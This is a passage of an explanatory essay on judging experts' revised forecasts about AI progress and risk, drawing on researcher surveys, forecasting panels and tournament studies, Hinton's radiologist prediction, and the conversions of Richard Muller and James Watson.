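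The median would still be 5% even if the most worried 40% of researchers had all doubled their estimates. That worried minority is large enough to matter, because the mean answer to the 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 16.2%, more than three times the median, as Kestin and Soares noted. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 48% already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and gave estimates of 10 to 20%, they joined a large group that already existed.

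Of the 2023 survey's respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the January 2024 headlines about the survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Surveys also have selection effects if worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that these effects distort the main result. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 15% of the people contacted took part. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others but expected AI sooner and gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate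 would have pulled the survey's overall estimate down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". Other researchers have since asked different questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at AI companies.

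*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That shows widespread concern, but a researcher could want a slowdown because of a 5% risk or a 50% one. The survey result also doesn't show how much anyone's view has changed.

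### Asking the same people again

A better way to measure changes of mind is to ask the same people the same questions twice. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters* (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely.

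*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the panel's ratings of how large AI's impact would be by 2040, given in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On the scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

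Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% of the group (about 40 people) raised their answer by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point, so about 11 more people moved up than down, or 4% of the group. If the press had reported these changes at the rates in the invented example, the public would have seen 32 people moving up and three moving down.

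The scale measures the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert's date for it was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date with a 50% chance would be in the late 2050s. The experts expected more from AI than they had a year earlier, but their timelines were still much longer than Hinton's ten years or less.

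The institute has also studied whether argument brings people's views closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters discussed existential risks in four stages over four months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

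In the spring of 2023, while Hinton and Bengio were going public, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups were well informed, so they were mostly hearing arguments they already knew. Argument alone probably won't lead to many reversals like Hinton's. The groups were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the worried group gave about 40% and the sceptics about 30%, so much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

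### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts every few months, so outsiders can see its members move in both directions. In the spring, they shortened their timelines after expecting later dates for a while. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group's forecasts "haven't changed much".

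Less than three months later, their forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the update, the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

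Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. An observation with a 4% probability can justify multiplying a credence by up to 25, and this change was well within that limit. The group had also written the 4% down in advance, which makes its surprise easier to trust than Hinton's memory of what he used to expect. METR's figure is uncertain, though, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

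Other people revised their views in response to the same report, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected their revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who two months earlier had put the risk of losing control within a year at 4%, warned of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Because these revisions share one main source, together they are little more evidence than a single revision would be.

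Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but complained that many people should have updated earlier, since the companies had already been describing their own acceleration. He put the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 at under 50%, and he worried that some people were now overreacting. If he is right about the delay, the news in November was based partly on evidence that had been available for months.

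Lifland and colleagues revised their dates for superhuman AI but gave no new figure for the chance that people would lose control once it exists. They did write that companies are not on track to align it, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown. But a reader who already expected superhuman AI in 2027 would have found little in the revision to worry them more.

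## How revised opinions have fared

The AI Futures Project revises its published dates every few months, whereas Hinton and Bengio each made one large public change in 2023. Researchers have tested whether frequent revisions or single large ones go with better forecasts on questions whose answers are now known.

### Small steps and large ones

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as changes of leadership in Zimbabwe, and could revise them as often as they liked until the question closed. The study covers 515 forecasters and 481 questions. For each person, the researchers split the questions at random into two halves, then measured how often and how far the person revised their forecasts on one half and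 how accurate the person was on the other.

They scored accuracy on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5.

| Size of revisions | Frequency of revisions | Forecasters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large | Frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small | Infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large | Infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.292 by putting 62% on the right answer, and 0.432 by putting 54% on it. So the people who made rare, large changes to their forecasts did little better than guessing.

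A single large reversal looks like the pattern in the bottom row of the table. On the assumptions used earlier, Bengio's credence in superhuman AI by 2043 rose by 70 percentage points, compared with an average revision of 20 points in the tournament.

But the study also found that the size of a person's revisions predicted the error in their first forecast almost three times as strongly as the error in their last. People who start near the right answer don't need to move far, so a large revision is mainly a sign that the old view was wrong. The change in Hinton's and Bengio's views is therefore strong evidence against their calm about AI risk before 2023 and only weak evidence against what they have believed since.

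Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, and accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%, and 65% of the forecasters would have been more accurate if they had made larger revisions.

People who re-entered the same forecast instead of changing it were slightly less accurate, though this difference disappeared among superforecasters. Hinton did something similar when he kept his estimate at 10 to 20% despite becoming more worried.

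The findings may not carry over well to AI. Half of the questions ran for less than three months, and the relevant news was often subtle. The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which release a few very informative results. The release of a much better AI model is more like a trial result than a month of diplomatic news. Hinton may also have changed his mind in many small steps before 2023 and announced them all at once.

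### What one great success proves

Hinton owes much of his authority to having been right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong. To study what this kind of success indicates about a person's judgment, the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation by economic experts for *The Wall Street Journal*. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six of them, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, while the others missed by 17.4% on average.

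Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most other forecasters expected it to be low, after visiting a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are occasionally right. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless. Each careful forecaster predicts an extreme outcome in 2% of quarters and is right half of those times, so they correctly predict one in 1% of quarters. Each reckless forecaster predicts an extreme outcome in 20%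 of quarters and is right a tenth of those times, so they correctly predict one in 2% of quarters.

A hit is therefore twice as likely from a reckless forecaster as from a careful one. Someone who hears only about a forecaster's hit should raise their estimate of the chance that the forecaster is reckless from 20% to 33%, and to 50% after a second hit. The reckless group is identifiable by its misses, which come in 18% of quarters and rarely make the news.

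Unlike Sohn, Hinton helped to make his own prediction come true. Nobody can cause high inflation by predicting it, but in 2012 Hinton and two students won a well-known image-recognition contest with a neural network that got about 15% of images wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. He told Mitchell that he had also realised early that video-game chips were ideal for training such networks. Building neural networks for forty years is closer to sprinting than to trading. Denrell limits his argument to fields like trading, where luck plays a large part, and says it doesn't apply to sprinting, where nobody reaches the Olympic final without skill.

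Still, the public knows Hinton because his long commitment to neural networks succeeded. Other researchers spent whole careers on unfashionable ideas that failed, and reporters rarely ask them about AI risk. Persisting through decades of indifference is also a different skill from assigning good probabilities to dates, so Hinton's success is much weaker evidence for his predicted dates than for his sense of what neural networks can learn.

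### The radiologists

Hinton made his best-known dated forecast on 27 October 2016, at a Creative Destruction Lab conference at the University of Toronto's business school. *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a mostly retired radiologist, quotes it most fully. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said "People should stop training radiologists now" and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, then added that "it might be ten years".

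Later accounts have changed some details of Hinton's prediction. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* mentions only the five-year estimate. In June 2026, Hinton recalled making the prediction in a lecture at a hospital, not in a public statement. He had also made it at a hospital, as he told the conference, but the famous version is the one he gave at the conference, which is on video.

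Witnesses also disagree about how seriously Hinton meant it. Synced's *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (2017), written by someone who attended, calls it a joke that Hinton often made. The economist Joshua Gans, who also attended, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that no one else on stage objected. Bengio, who was also on stage, joked during the panel that serious scientists don't give timelines.

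Gans separates Hinton's forecast, that AI would read the scans, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hospitals can't find enough of them. (The shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco area that Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets against the forecast is a shortage of technologists, who operate the scanners. Hinton's remark was not about them.)

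The forecast did better, though it was late. By October 2021, no AI system could do the general work of reading scans. On 18 September 2026, about five weeks before the ten years ran out, researchers at Alibaba and a Chinese university hospital published a model called RADAR in *Science*. They trained it on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans, and it recognises 146 findings, according to the abstract of *RADAR*. In a test on the scans of 300 patients, it outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on average, and the three who beat it were all senior, according to The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

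That is one part of the body and one kind of scan, and radiologists normally know a patient's symptoms and history. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists were more accurate than every AI system tested on a balanced set of questions about chest X-rays. The study classed some systems as ignoring the image. So Hinton's "ten years" prediction came true for some scans but not others.

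He explained the error in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), saying he had not allowed for hospitals doing more scans as reading them became cheaper. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and took a post that consisted only of interpreting scans. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes about a third of most radiologists' time. There are also legal obstacles, since US public health insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

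Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing of AI replacing radiologists but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. A radiology resident had already complained in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton had postponed the date by another 10 or 15 years, and that people can always update such predictions however often they fail. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his later estimate that he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives 2031, slightly earlier than the 2033 to 2038 implied by his 2023 statement.

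Hinton expected AI to take over reading scans sooner than it did, but by his own account he expected general AI too late, so multiplying all his dates by three would not correct them. He was weakest outside his own field. He was roughly right about what networks would learn to see, but he misjudged hospitals, patients and insurers. The step from superhuman AI to catastrophe also depends partly on institutions that he knows no better than other people do, and governments may react faster or more slowly than he expects. But AI companies face few rules like the insurers' when they use their own models, so the delays in medicine are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread inside those companies.

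### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts that he and others had made about AI since early 2025. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true.

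| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
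| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered two years after ChatGPT came out, when many of them had already shortened their timelines, but their forecast was still about 28 years too late. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given the same event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

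The superforecasters earned their title forecasting world politics, where they typically changed a forecast by about 11 percentage points at a time, roughly half the average. They had the best record of small, frequent revisions but did worst on AI, which fits the researchers' warning in the tournament study about fields with large shifts.

Todd's forecasts became more accurate after 2025, when he corrected two mistakes. Early that year he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

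Todd's scoring is biased towards finding that people underestimated AI progress. He published it in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. A forecast of 3 hours by December was already wrong if AI had reached 3 hours in April, but one that looked too high could still come true. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion for the companies' revenue looked too high but had two months left. This bias can't explain misses as large as the two in mathematics, though. Nearly all the misses follow from one mistake about the speed of AI progress, so they aren't independent. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

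The results support the people who shortened their timelines in 2023 over those who didn't. They do not confirm Hinton's dates, since even 2028, the start of his first range, has not arrived. They also don't test views about danger. Two researchers with the same timeline would get the same score on every question in the table even if one put the chance of losing control at 1% and the other at 50%. Forecasting progress well is some sign of good judgment, but a person who is good at extending a trend can still be bad at predicting what a machine smarter than people would do.

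### Richard Muller and the thermometers

The physicist Richard Muller, of the University of California, Berkeley, once doubted the records of global warming. He suspected that cities had grown up around weather stations, that many thermometers were badly placed, and that scientists had selected and adjusted the data in ways that exaggerated the trend. He set up a team to reanalyse the records, with some funding from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire whose foundations had funded opponents of climate policy.

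In 2011 the team reported that the warming was real and that earlier groups had measured it correctly. In July 2012 Muller announced in *The New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that people were almost entirely the cause of the warming. His team found that land temperatures had risen by about 1.5°C in 250 years, and that carbon dioxide matched the temperature curve far better than volcanic eruptions, solar activity or the other candidates did.

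He was right. In 2021 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, called human influence on the climate unequivocal, and its best estimate was that people had caused about all of the observed warming. But climate scientists learned little from his conversion, because in 2007 the panel had already put the chance that people caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century at over 90%.

The same announcement can shift one person's view much more than another's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Muller's team had a 95% chance of confirming the old records if they were sound and a 10% chance if they were badly flawed, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. A member of the public who thought it 50% likely that the records were sound should move to about 90%. A climate scientist who was already at 98% should move to about 99.8%. The team also published its data and methods, so both could read the analysis,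 and Muller's opinion added little further evidence for anyone who had.

Muller's reversal was also smaller than it sounded. In 2003, while criticising a famous graph of past temperatures, he wrote that carbon dioxide would probably prove to be the worst pollutant in history. Like Hinton, he had accepted part of the argument that there was a danger long before he publicly changed his mind.

Muller named his doubts, designed a study that could have come out either way, and reported the result. Hinton and Bengio were instead surprised by products that other people released. Their surprise is evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand which result would show that they had been wrong, and no comparable study has tested whether people can control superhuman AI.

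### James Watson and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Researchers largely complied. The following February a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work.

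Watson had turned against the restrictions by the time of the conference, and within a few years he was saying publicly that he regretted signing the letter. Governments had written detailed rules, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some of the work for months. He thought this had held back valuable research to guard against an imaginary danger.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA in more than fifty years, which is consistent with his revised opinion. On its own, though, this is weak evidence about who was right in 1974. A 5% risk of disaster would still have left a 95% chance that nothing happened, and a 0.1% risk would have left a 99.9% chance, so the good outcome favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.05. The containment rules may also have helped prevent a disaster.

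Experiments are better evidence than the outcome. In 1979 US researchers reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Watson had changed his mind about four years earlier, so he reached the right view before the best evidence for it existed. He also had a stake in the question because he ran a laboratory that studied tumour viruses.

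The letter's signatories could reasonably have asked for a pause even if they thought disaster unlikely, because seven months of delay did little harm compared with an epidemic. A listener who assumed Watson signed because he thought the danger probable might have read too much into both his signature and his later regret.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Muller's and Watson's records do not give a single success rate to apply to Hinton, because the rate depends on whether one counts their final views or the alarms they raised. Both men's final views were right, but only Muller's alarm was justified.

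Neither count would be strong evidence even if someone had drawn the cases at random. Suppose a person starts by thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After one right answer and one wrong one, they should be 90% sure the rate is between 14% and 86%. After two right answers instead, the range would be 37% to 98%.

These cases are well known because a famous scientist changed sides, and useful as examples because the outcome is clear, so they are not a random sample. Someone who wanted to discredit late conversions could have picked Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and in his sixties became convinced that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds, which trials found they don't do for most people. To measure the success rate, researchers would have to list every public reversal by a senior scientist in some set of fields, including the obscure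 ones, before looking at how any turned out.

On human extinction, even that list could include only false alarms, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction.
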